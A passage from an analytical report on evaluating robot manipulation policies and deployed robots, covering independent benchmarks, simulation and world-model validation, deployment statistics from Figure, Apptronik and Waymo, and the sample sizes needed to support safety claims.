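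Ideally, an outsider would repeat the maker's own test of a policy and then try the policy elsewhere. None of these studies repeated Physical Intelligence's own tests of π0.5, but outsiders have trained and tested the model often enough that their results can be compared with one another.

| Test of π0.5 | Training demonstrations per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Table30, a separate policy for each task | Up to 1,000 | 43.7% |
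| Table30, one policy for each type of robot | About 50 | 17.7% |
| *RoboDojo*, physical tasks | 100 | 12.8% |
| VLA-REPLICA, familiar tasks | 50 | 54% |
| VLA-REPLICA, altered tasks | None for the altered versions | 35% |
| *RoboColosseum*, Fine-tune Track | 100 | 0% to 93.6%, depending on the robot |

The amount of training data doesn't explain the order. The choice of tasks probably matters more, as two table-clearing tasks show. In the canteen task from *RoboColosseum*, the robot only had to add four items to a tray, and π0.5 never failed. In Table30, the robot had to put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a basket, and π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 10 trials. The version of π0.5 trained on all of that robot's tasks together succeeded in 3 of 10, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

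Results for stacking bowls were more similar. π0.5 succeeded in 10 of 10 trials in Table30, 23 of 25 in *RoboColosseum* and 6 of 10 in *RoboDojo*, and each test used a different robot. An outsider's success rate therefore needs to be reported with the same details as a maker's. Otherwise, a company can quote whichever independent test suits its robot best.

### Who trains the policy?

When outsiders train a policy, it may perform worse than if its developer had trained it. *RoboColosseum* trained every policy on the same demonstrations, using each developer's recommended recipe with some adjustments. An early set-up for GR00T N1.7 trained only part of the model and updated it too few times. The policy then gave the same output whatever the situation, so the team changed the set-up. Such a failure is easy to spot, but a recipe that lowers a policy's score by ten percentage points might go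 unnoticed.

GR00T's training also varied by robot. For the SO-101 arm, the team followed the default settings and did not train the part of the model that processes images and language. For the other robots, it trained the whole model. GR00T ranked first by success rate on the SO-101, third on the Franka and last on the YAM. The tasks and robots differed too, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the drop in rank was due to the training.

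RoboChallenge avoids this problem by letting makers train and run their own policies, but then nobody can check what is running. The maker could instead train the policy and give the finished checkpoint to an outsider, who runs it on a computer the maker can't reach. Yakefu and colleagues rejected a similar arrangement because getting someone else's software to work correctly is difficult. This should be much easier for a complete robot with its own computer.

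### Organisers with models of their own

Some of the people running these tests also build the policies. Pertsch, who helped run RoboArena, led the paper on π0-FAST, its strongest policy. At least five members of the *RoboColosseum* team also worked on MolmoAct2, the leading VLA in every category of its Open Track. Neither study shows any sign that the organisers favoured their own work, and blinding stopped the evaluators from doing so deliberately. In RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track, π0.5 succeeded more often than MolmoAct2 on all three robots where any policy succeeded.

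But organisers also choose the hardware, and blinding can't correct for that. The two-armed robot in *RoboColosseum* uses the MolmoAct2 project's set-up. For both that robot and the SO-101, all five VLAs in the Open Track trained on the project's data. A model may do better with cameras and recordings that its developers chose. MolmoAct2 did much worse in the simulated part of *RoboDojo*, where it came 20th of 30 policies with a success rate of 0.38%. The tasks were very different and almost every policy did badly, so this is weak evidence of a home advantage. Testing the same policies on hardware that no competitor designed would test for one more clearly.

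*RoboDojo* bars companies from funding or operating its official tests. The rule removes commercial pressure, but academics also have their own models to promote. A published list of the organisers' connections to each entry would help readers judge both kinds of interest.

### Robots that nobody submits

The introduction to *RoboColosseum* mentions compelling demonstrations from Dyna Robotics, Sunday, Skild AI and Generalist AI, but the eight systems tested include none of these companies' models, which may be far better. Sunday claims more than 99% success at folding clothes in unfamiliar homes. That is much higher than any Open Track result, but it covers a single job, and outsiders would need access to the robot to check it. By contrast, anyone can pay to use GPT-6 Astra, so testers don't have to wait for OpenAI to submit it.

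A company can have good reasons to avoid outside tests. It may want to protect its software, or its robot may not fit the benchmark's hardware. RoboArena lets developers host their own policies, so they can keep them private. *RoboDojo* requires developers to release the checkpoint before it will verify a result, which many companies will refuse to do. A leaderboard can therefore rarely include closed systems and also let everyone check the winner.

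*RoboDojo* also allows developers to test without publishing the results, which is useful while they are still improving a policy. But a company could test ten versions and publish only the best, which would bring back the problem of picking the best take. Platform operators know how many times each developer has used their robots, so they could print that number beside the published score.

Once a robot is on sale, outsiders can test it without the maker's cooperation. A consumer organisation could buy several table-clearing robots under another name and lend them to households chosen at random. It would get the same product as other customers, and the maker couldn't prepare for the test or withdraw a bad result. The organisation would still need to record the software version before every trial, because the maker could send out an update during the test.

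## Can simulated trials stand in for physical ones?

Physical tests on the scale of *RoboColosseum* need a large paid staff. Simulated trials need no one to clean up between runs, and a computer can run them overnight. But a company that simulates its robot clearing a dinner table 10,000 times has only measured the robot's performance in simulation, and it still needs evidence that physical trials would give similar results.

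Many simulated benchmarks aren't designed to show how well a policy would work on a physical robot. On LIBERO, researchers usually train and test policies in the same simulated world, so a score of 97% is little evidence of physical performance. Simulation is more useful to a buyer if it tests a policy meant for a physical robot in an imitation of that robot's surroundings.

### Physics simulators and world models

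A physics simulator contains a 3D model of the robot and of each object, including its weight and friction. It calculates the forces, advances the scene by a fraction of a second, draws what the robot's cameras would see, and repeats. Somebody has to build a model of every object, which is hard for cloth, liquids and leftovers.

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the result of an action, usually by generating video of it. The policy chooses its next movement from the generated images, the model generates the result, and the cycle repeats. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, trained one on 95,599 recordings of a robot arm in 564 scenes. About 19,000 were failures, which helps because the model also has to predict what happens when a policy makes a mistake. A tester can start a world model from photographs of a real table instead of building the table in 3D.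 But each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors can accumulate.

### SIMPLER: a good ranking with the wrong success rates

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a collection of physics simulations of two common robot set-ups. To match the robots' movements, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the same path as the physical one. To match the scene's appearance, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

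They then ran the same policies in simulation and on the physical robots, and measured agreement in two ways. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if the simulated and physical success rates lie on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

Here N is the number of policies and R is the physical success rate. The maximum covers only the policies j that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to policy i, and it is zero if there are none. Swapping two policies with nearly equal physical success rates therefore adds only a small penalty.

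The table shows results for picking up a Coke can. For the last column, Li and colleagues used a second simulator, Isaac Sim, and averaged over varied scenery instead of matching the real scene.

| Policy | Physical | Matched simulator | Isaac Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | 41.0% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% | 44.1% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | Not tested |
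| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | 38.0% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | 1.5% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | 4.4% |

The matched simulator gets the order of the top three policies wrong. The worst violation is 6.7 percentage points for each of the first two policies, 5.4 points for RT-2-X and zero for the other three. The average over all six policies is 3.1 points, an MMRV of 0.031. With only 75 physical trials per policy, the physical order of the top three could be due to chance.

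The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.976 in the matched simulator and 0.973 in Isaac Sim, even though Isaac Sim roughly halved the success rates of the best policies. Halving every rate leaves the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't detect this kind of error. A developer could use either simulator to discard weak checkpoints, but a buyer who relied on Isaac Sim would expect the fully trained RT-1 to fail more than half the time, when it actually fails about one time in seven. Li and colleagues say they aimed for reliable comparisons between policies rather than an exact copy of reality.

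SIMPLER also predicted a weakness before anyone had tested for it on a physical robot. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the arm, so the team wrapped the physical arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to zero, while that of RT-1-X, which had been less sensitive in simulation, fell from 76% to 52%. This prediction is stronger evidence for the simulator than agreement with results the team already knew.

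*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a physical arm. The two rankings were identical, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck, but every policy scored higher in simulation. SIMPLER's simulated rates were mostly too low, so a buyer can't assume that simulated rates always err in the same direction.

The top two entries in *SO-101 Bench* were an AI agent and Galaxea 0.5, the policy that the agent calls for grasping. In physical trials, the agent succeeded on 10 layouts where Galaxea failed, and Galaxea succeeded on 5 where the agent failed, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). In simulation, the split was 10 to 2 (p = 0.04). A team using only simulation would have concluded that the agent was better, which the physical trials did not confirm.

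*WorldEval* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for a physics simulator. The simulator reproduced the same robot, tasks and objects and used SIMPLER's methods for matching appearance, but it still fell short as a way to evaluate real policies. The paper presents a world model as a better alternative, so a comparison by a neutral team would be more convincing.

### World models also get the rates wrong

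Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the company compared the predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight checkpoints on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the checkpoints accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

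The team also used an image editor to add toys, coloured cloths and unfamiliar objects to photographs of the scene, then recreated the edited scenes physically. For the strongest policy, the world model correctly predicted that extra toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and a new object to handle the most. The correlation between predicted and physical success rates was 0.86, though it was based on only a few kinds of change. All the policies did badly with new objects, which made them harder to rank.

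Each generated trial lasted only eight seconds, far too short to clear a dinner table. The model also simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and sometimes an object appeared from nowhere. People still had to score the videos. Google DeepMind made both the policies and the simulator, so a test on another company's policies would be useful.

Guo and colleagues did test policies from another developer, Physical Intelligence, on seven tasks. The averages show the same pattern of a correct ranking and low rates:

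| Policy | Physical success rate | World-model success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 48% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 76% | 49% |

The world model's error depends heavily on the task, so dividing its success rates by about 0.6 would not correct them. For π0.5, the model predicted 55% success at stacking objects, compared with 65% in physical trials, and 5% at closing a laptop, compared with 70%. The policy approached the laptop lid about as often in both settings, so the model predicted what the policy would attempt much better than it predicted the physical contact. Guo and colleagues also noticed that policies on a physical robot often keep trying after a failed attempt, and that the model sometimes fails to reproduce this.

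### Correcting many simulated trials with a few physical ones

A simulator with the wrong success rates can still help if somebody measures its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim, which adapts a statistical technique known as prediction-powered inference. For the table-clearing robot, a simple version would work like this:

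1. Draw 1,100 dinner tables at random from the 2,000 family photographs in the sampling frame.
2. Simulate the robot clearing every one of them.
3. Choose 100 of the tables at random and recreate them for physical trials.
4. For each of those 100, subtract the simulated result from the physical one, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The average difference estimates the simulator's error.
5. Add this average to the simulated success rate for the other 1,000 tables.

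With Y for a physical result and f for a simulated one, the estimate is

R = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ)

where the first sum covers the N = 1,000 tables that were only simulated, and the second covers the n = 100 pairs. Suppose the robot succeeds on 72% of the 1,000 simulated tables. On the 100 paired tables, it succeeds 80 times physically and 74 times in simulation. The simulator's rate is 6 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 78%.

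This estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that the team chooses the physical cases at random. Whether it is more precise than the 100 physical trials alone depends on the standard error:

√(Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N)

Simulation helps if this is smaller than the standard error of the physical trials alone, √(Var(Y)/n), which is 4.0 points here. The simulator's average error is 6 points in every row of the next table. The rows differ only in how often the simulated and physical results disagree on individual tables.

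| Success only in the physical trial | Success only in simulation | Standard error | Equivalent number of physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tables | 1 table | 3.1 points | 166 |
| 10 tables | 4 tables | 4.0 points | 102 |
| 18 tables | 12 tables | 5.6 points | 51 |

Simulation saves the team 66 physical trials in the first row, but in the last row the team would have done better to ignore the simulator. A simulator can therefore have a large error and still be very useful, if the error is consistent. Running more simulated trials can't make up for a poor simulator, because it shrinks only the second term under the square root.

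Randomness in the robot's policy can make even a perfect simulator look inaccurate. If a robot has a 50% chance of clearing a particular table, one trial in a perfect simulator will disagree with one physical trial half the time. Badithela and colleagues therefore ran 20 simulated trials from slightly different positions around each physical starting point and averaged the results.

SureSim was tested on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with trials graded by progress scores. With 60 paired results, it reduced the number of physical trials needed by more than 25% for a policy trained on one task and by more than 20% for a version of π0. For π0, going beyond about 500 extra simulations hardly narrowed the confidence interval.

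Simulation no longer reduced the number of physical trials needed when the team tested π0 from only the three easiest starting positions. π0's physical progress score averaged 0.98, and the simulator could not predict the rare failures. The variance of the difference between physical and simulated scores was 0.029, about twice the variance of the physical scores (0.014). Commercial robots need to be reliable before anyone will buy them, so a simulator that can't predict their occasional failures won't replace many physical trials.

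The simulated cases also have to represent the same distribution as the physical ones. Badithela and colleagues didn't have enough 3D models of real objects, so they took the extra simulated objects from another collection and removed those unlike anything in the physical set. In the π0 test with all four starting positions, the simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. The correction added less than 0.01, so the final estimate was about 0.78, compared with 0.825 in the physical trials. If the extra objects were harder than those the robot will meet in use, this estimate is too low, and running more simulations won't reveal the problem.

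If the goal is only to rank policies, simulation can instead supply the rough starting order for *AnyRank* (Badithela and colleagues), which initially gives more of the error allowance to the pairs of policies that look easiest to separate.

### When two policies get different tests

Simulation can give different policies different tests, though researchers often assume that it gives them all the same one. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, documents a fault that can cause this in LeRobot, a widely available robotics program, when it runs LIBERO. To save time, the program runs several copies of a scene side by side, and each copy moves to a new starting arrangement when its trial ends. If some trials end sooner than others, the copies no longer advance together. With four copies, the second round should have used arrangements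 4, 5, 6 and 7, but it used 20, 5, 22 and 7.

Trial 5 for a fast policy could then start from a different arrangement than trial 5 for a slow one. A paired test such as McNemar's would treat the two as the same case. Islam uses invented outcomes to show that pairing the wrong trials could turn an inconclusive result (p = 0.11) into an apparently decisive one (p = 0.00003).

Islam produced the fault with simple controllers that stopped after a set time, not with real policies. When all the trials in a run had the same length, the arrangements matched in all 160 pairs. Real policies finish some trials sooner than others, so they could plausibly trigger the fault, but nobody knows how many published results it affects. In another mode, which ran only one copy, every trial began from the same arrangement, so ten trials would have tested a single case. Islam could not tell whether LeRobot or the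 test set-up caused this. Researchers can catch both problems by recording each trial's actual starting arrangement and checking it before they compare policies.

Even with identical starting arrangements, a policy that chooses its movements partly at random will get different scores in different runs. Suppose a benchmark has 500 fixed arrangements, and a policy always succeeds on 400 of them and has a 50% chance on each of the other 100. Its true success rate is 90%, but two runs will differ by at least two percentage points nearly a fifth of the time. A laboratory that made ten runs and published the best would report about 91.5%. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices, makes a run repeatable, but its score may still be unusually high or low. Averaging over several seeds is better, as Li and colleagues did with three for the Octo policies.

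World models can also give different results for commands that produce the same physical movement. If a robot's joint is at 30 degrees, "go to 40 degrees" and "turn by 10 degrees" have the same effect. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, trained a model on commands in the first form. It picked the correct action for reaching a goal 53% of the time, but when they rewrote the same commands in the second form, it was correct 15% of the time. Training on both forms raised this to about 40%, but failed on data from a simpler robot.

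This result shows how a world model could rank two equally good policies far apart because their developers wrote the commands differently. It doesn't show that Veo or Ctrl-World has the same weakness, since the model in that study predicts abstract features of an image, not video. Guo and colleagues convert each policy's commands into arm positions before giving them to Ctrl-World. Anyone using a world model to compare policies should do something similar and check the conversion's accuracy on recorded movements.

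## What do records from working deployments show?

A deployment record comes from the places where a robot works, so it includes greasy stacks as often as a family leaves them, while a simulator relies on someone's guess. The record also covers months of wear. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told Understanding AI (2026) that after some time in the field, a few of the company's humanoids started falling over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable, and standing up pushed the cable back in. Fifty trials with a new robot would almost certainly have missed this fault.

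Deployment records are the most direct test of the claim a buyer cares about. But the company deploying the system usually decides which sites to enter, what to count and when to leave.

### How an accurate record can mislead

Suppose 200 households own the table-clearing robot and ask it to clear 12,000 tables in three months. It declines 1,500 requests, clears 7,600 tables alone, clears 1,900 with help from a remote operator, and fails at the other 1,000. The maker could truthfully say that the robot cleared 90% of the tables it attempted, counting those cleared with help. A household that doesn't want a stranger looking through the cameras might count only the tables the robot cleared alone, which are 63% of all requests. Readers couldn't calculate either rate if the maker advertised only "9,500 tables cleared".

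Results also depend on which sites companies choose. According to Understanding AI, companies deploy humanoids on tasks that vary too much for conventional automation, but not so much that current policies fail. Success at such sites is therefore weak evidence about others. Companies can also make a site easier. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) points out that engineers can often arrange a production line so that parts arrive in predictable positions, whereas people constantly move clothes, toys and furniture around a home. If a factory builds a rack that holds every part at the same angle, a buyer without that rack should expect a lower success rate.

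A deployment record can improve because dissatisfied customers leave. Suppose a robot completes 95% of jobs at six factories and 60% at four others, with the same number of jobs at each, for an average of 81%. If the four factories with the lower rate return their robots and the company reports only current customers, the average rises to 95%, although the robot is no better.

### Throughput, interventions and time between failures

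Throughput is the number of units of work a robot completes per hour. The hours should include stoppages, because they delay the customer's work too. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Understanding AI cites, said in July 2026 that Unitree's G1 humanoid could work for 5 to 15 minutes before needing 10 minutes of rest to avoid overheating. On that schedule, a robot that moves 60 items an hour while running would move only 20 to 36 per hour of the shift.

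Interventions per hour is the number of interventions divided by the robot's operating hours. Mean time between failures is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If ten robots run for 100 hours each and fail five times in all, the mean is 200 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/200), or 82% for a 40-hour week. The rate may not be constant, however. Agility's leg fault, for example, appeared only with age.

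Availability also depends on repair time. A robot that fails every ten hours and restarts in five minutes is available 99% of the time. One that fails every 100 hours and then waits two days for a technician is available 68% of the time.

Success rates multiply over the steps of a task, as they do over the items on a table. If clearing a table takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure makes the whole task fail, the robot clears the table only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To clear it 95% of the time, the robot would need a 99.7% success rate on each step. Noticing mistakes can be as useful as avoiding them. If the robot could retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, it would clear about 95% of tables. The real gain would be smaller, because whatever caused the first failure, such as a slippery glass, would probably still be a problem on the second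 try.

A remote operator can have the same effect. If the robot completes each of 20 steps 95% of the time, it fails one step per dinner on average. An operator who fixes about one step per dinner could therefore raise the success rate from 36% to almost 100%, and the family couldn't tell from the clear table whether anyone had helped.

Remote assistance is a legitimate part of a service, but it costs money and limits how fast the service can grow. If each robot needs help h times an hour for m minutes at a time, one operator can serve at most 60/(hm) robots. With two-minute interventions, that is five robots if each needs help six times an hour, or 60 if each needs it once every two hours. The practical limit is lower because several robots may need help at once. A company should also count advice separately from control, since telling a robot which cup to pick up is much less help than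 steering its arm.

### The 96% at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the VLA that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 as the company's most capable. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a proof of concept on Mercedes production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets from a bin and put them into containers for the line, succeeding 96% of the time.

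It is unclear what counted as one success. If the 96% refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, the robot would fill only about 66% of containers without an error. 凤凰网 notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. Both 24 out of 25 and 960 out of 1,000 are 96%, but the confidence interval is 80% to 99.9% for the first and 95% to 97% for the second. The pace determines how many failures somebody has to deal with. At 60 brackets an hour, a 4% failure rate means about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift.

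凤凰网 describes the sorting as autonomous, but the policy had been specially prepared. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved its performance, which then dropped only slightly on the production line. The size of that drop would help other factories judge how well laboratory results carry over.

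The same article gives laboratory success rates for Gemini Robotics 2.5 on other tasks. The model served pastries with tongs in 100% of trials, took down a hanging cup in 75%, swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% and folded trousers in 40%. A buyer who wants the robot for a different job therefore shouldn't expect 96%. The 96% figure also comes from companies with an interest in the project's success, and no outside tester has confirmed it.

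### Figure's robots at BMW

In February 2025 Brett Adcock, chief executive of the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, wrote in a LinkedIn post about the company's contract with BMW that it had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". When Fortune (2025) asked BMW for details, a spokesman said that only one Figure robot worked at the South Carolina plant at any given time, moving parts outside production hours.

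The later record is much more substantial. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports an 11-month deployment with ten-hour weekday shifts, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. According to Assembly Magazine (2025), two robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, and a conventional industrial robot welded them. BMW Group confirms that the robots supported production of more than 30,000 cars, though it gives the period as ten months. This confirmation from a customer is useful, even if BMW also benefits from good publicity about the project.

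The 90,000 parts loaded in 1,250 hours come to 72 an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and about three per car. The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, which would fill about half the weekdays in 11 months if one robot worked at a time. Early testing probably explains part of the shortfall, since Figure says full operation on an active line came later, but the totals don't separate days of testing from days when the robot was broken.

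Assembly Magazine lists goals for the robots' cycle time, placement accuracy and interventions. Figure's published highlights include an estimated 1.2 million steps walked, but not how often people intervened. A robot could load 90,000 parts even if it needed help every ten minutes. The later totals also don't show that Adcock's "fleet" existed in February 2025, because robots that worked on the line later in the year may not have been there in February.

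### Warehouses and homes

Agility keeps its deployed Digit humanoids in enclosures away from human workers, according to Understanding AI. It plans to let them work near people by making them slow down or stop when someone approaches. Years without an injury inside the enclosures would be weak evidence about safety outside them, since nobody would have been within reach. Velagapudi was open about the leg fault, but said only that it affected "a few robots", without giving the total. Three robots out of ten would be a much higher failure rate than three out of 300.

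In May 2026, a reporter from Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off shelves in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took about 40 seconds per item, or 90 items an hour. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast, but the reporter did not see this. The robot also needed about five minutes of training for each new product. A warehouse that added 100 products a month would spend more than eight hours a month on this training, which a count of interventions during operation would not include.

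Home deployments are at an earlier stage. Understanding AI reports that 1X aims to put its humanoids in homes by the end of 2026, but told the *Wall Street Journal* that families with young children could not join this year's testing programme. This is a reasonable precaution with a robot that can fall over, but it excludes many of the homes with toys on the floor. Understanding AI expects home deployments to be limited at first, and some to rely heavily on teleoperation, as Tau's cleaning service already does.

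Sunday's reported folding results are more detailed, but they come from only 20 homes. Even if the company had chosen those homes at random and the robot had worked well in all of them, it could still work badly in up to 17% of similar homes.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars have the most developed public record of any autonomous robot. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Regardless of who was at fault, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. There were also 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of 58.

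The human benchmark needs careful matching, because people drive on different roads and don't report every crash. Waymo constructs it in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage data for the counties where its cars operate, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.
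3. It adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report to the police, about 32% of the total.
4. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first rate would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

The estimate of unreported crashes favours Waymo, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so the comparison shows whether Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them, not whether they are safer than an attentive person in a new car.

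Waymo's safety research has passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The most recent paper covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo now applies the same peer-reviewed methods to the longer record, but the reviewers have not checked the latest totals.

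Outsiders can recalculate those totals because Waymo publishes its crash report numbers alongside its mileage. Waymo (2025) also provides release notes that explain changes to the data and link to older versions. US regulators require operators to report crashes and can investigate gaps, but the mileage comes from Waymo, so readers have to trust the company more on mileage than on crashes.

The 82% is an average over places with very different human drivers:

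| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate was slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its advantage over human drivers was much larger in San Francisco because the human rate there was more than three times as high. An 82% reduction therefore may not carry over to a new city, even on ordinary streets.

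### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

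The suspension doesn't contradict the 82% figure, because the human benchmark excludes freeways, but it shows why that average shouldn't be applied to them. Freeways have higher speeds, fewer places to stop and different kinds of closure, and 271 million miles driven mostly on other roads can't establish how a car will respond to a situation it has rarely encountered. The incidents also don't show that Waymo's cars crash more than human drivers do on freeways, which would require a separate comparison on the same kind of road.

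Crash statistics would have missed this problem because the cars hit nothing, but regulators need to know about dangerous behaviour even when it doesn't cause a crash. It also matters that several cars were involved, because cars with the same software can all misread the same closure, whereas human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. A confidence interval that treats every incident as independent may therefore be too narrow.

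A crash rate per mile also reflects the whole service, including any remote help from staff. That is the right measure for passengers, but judging whether the service would stay as safe with ten times as many cars also requires knowing how often the cars request help and how long they wait for it.

### What a public record should contain

For the table-clearing robot, a useful record would include:

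| Entry | What it lets a buyer check |
|---|---|
| Every home that received a robot, with start and end dates and reasons for leaving | Whether the average covers only satisfied customers |
| How the company chose the homes, and what it changed in them | Whether the buyer's home is similar |
| Requests, refusals, attempts and completed jobs | The success rate under any of the usual definitions |
| Scheduled, running and repair hours | Throughput and availability |
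| Interventions on site, remote advice and remote control, with the minutes each took | How much of the work people did |
| Injuries, breakages, safety stops and near misses | Dangerous behaviour, including cases that caused no harm |
| The policy version for every job | Whether an update changed the results |
| Downloadable data with dated corrections | The company's arithmetic |

Households would need to agree to this, and the company could publish the counts without addresses or video. It should also measure how well people do the same job. If families break a plate once in every 200 dinners, a robot that breaks one in every 300 dinners is an improvement, but a buyer can't tell without knowing the families' rate. Measuring the rate of serious injuries would take a far longer record, because they should be much rarer than broken plates.

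The law requires driverless-car companies to report crashes, but a voluntary record needs some other check. An auditor could choose 50 owners at random, including some who returned their robots, and ask them to tally a week's dinners, failures and calls for help. If their tallies differed much from the company's log for the same week, buyers would have good reason to distrust the rest of the log.

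## What evidence does a safety claim need?

A log of 12,000 dinners gives a useful estimate of how often a robot breaks plates, but it may not contain a single serious injury. If it doesn't, a maker that wants to call the robot safe has to work out how much the absence of serious injuries proves. It also has to decide what counts as harm, because a robot can hurt someone while completing a task.

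### Safe, successful, or both

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scored safety and success separately in simulated trials. In one task, a robot has to water a plant near a power strip and should move the strip first. With a watering can that was hard to grip, GPT-4o mini watered the plant in 64% of trials and did so safely in 36%. With an easier grip, it watered the plant every time but never safely. The success rate alone would have shown a large improvement.

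Looking only at safety can be just as misleading. On four tasks, the team explicitly told a larger model, GPT-4o, to deal with the hazard. The share of trials that ended safely rose from 66% to 73%, but the share that ended safely with the task done fell from 59% to 21%. A robot that never moves would have a perfect safety score, so a maker should report both how often the robot does the job safely and how often it causes harm.

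Harms also differ in severity. A family might accept one broken plate in 300 dinners, but not one burned child. If a maker combines the two into an average "harm score", a reduction in breakages can hide an increase in burns. Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits, so someone has to set a limit for each kind of harm before the trials begin.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot harms someone with probability p at each dinner, and the dinners are independent. The chance of n dinners without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

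(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials with no harm, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. (The exact intervals used earlier for success rates leave 2.5% at each end, so they give a slightly higher ceiling of 3.7/n.)

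If 300 trials cause no harm, the ceiling on the harm rate is 1%. At that rate, a robot used once every evening in a home would harm someone almost four times a year, and robots in 1,000 such homes would cause ten injuries a day. If one of the 300 trials did cause harm, the ceiling would rise to about 1.6%.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean dinners needed | One robot, one dinner a day | 1,000 robots |
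|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years | A month |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8,200 years | 8 years |

A large fleet makes the lower rows feasible, but it also makes customers the test subjects. Like a success rate, the ceiling applies only to conditions similar to those in the trials.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Driverless-car developers faced this problem first. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a car would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used the same binomial reasoning, with a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour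 would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's whole record is about the same distance, at 271 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that some claims would require hundreds of billions of miles, and that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

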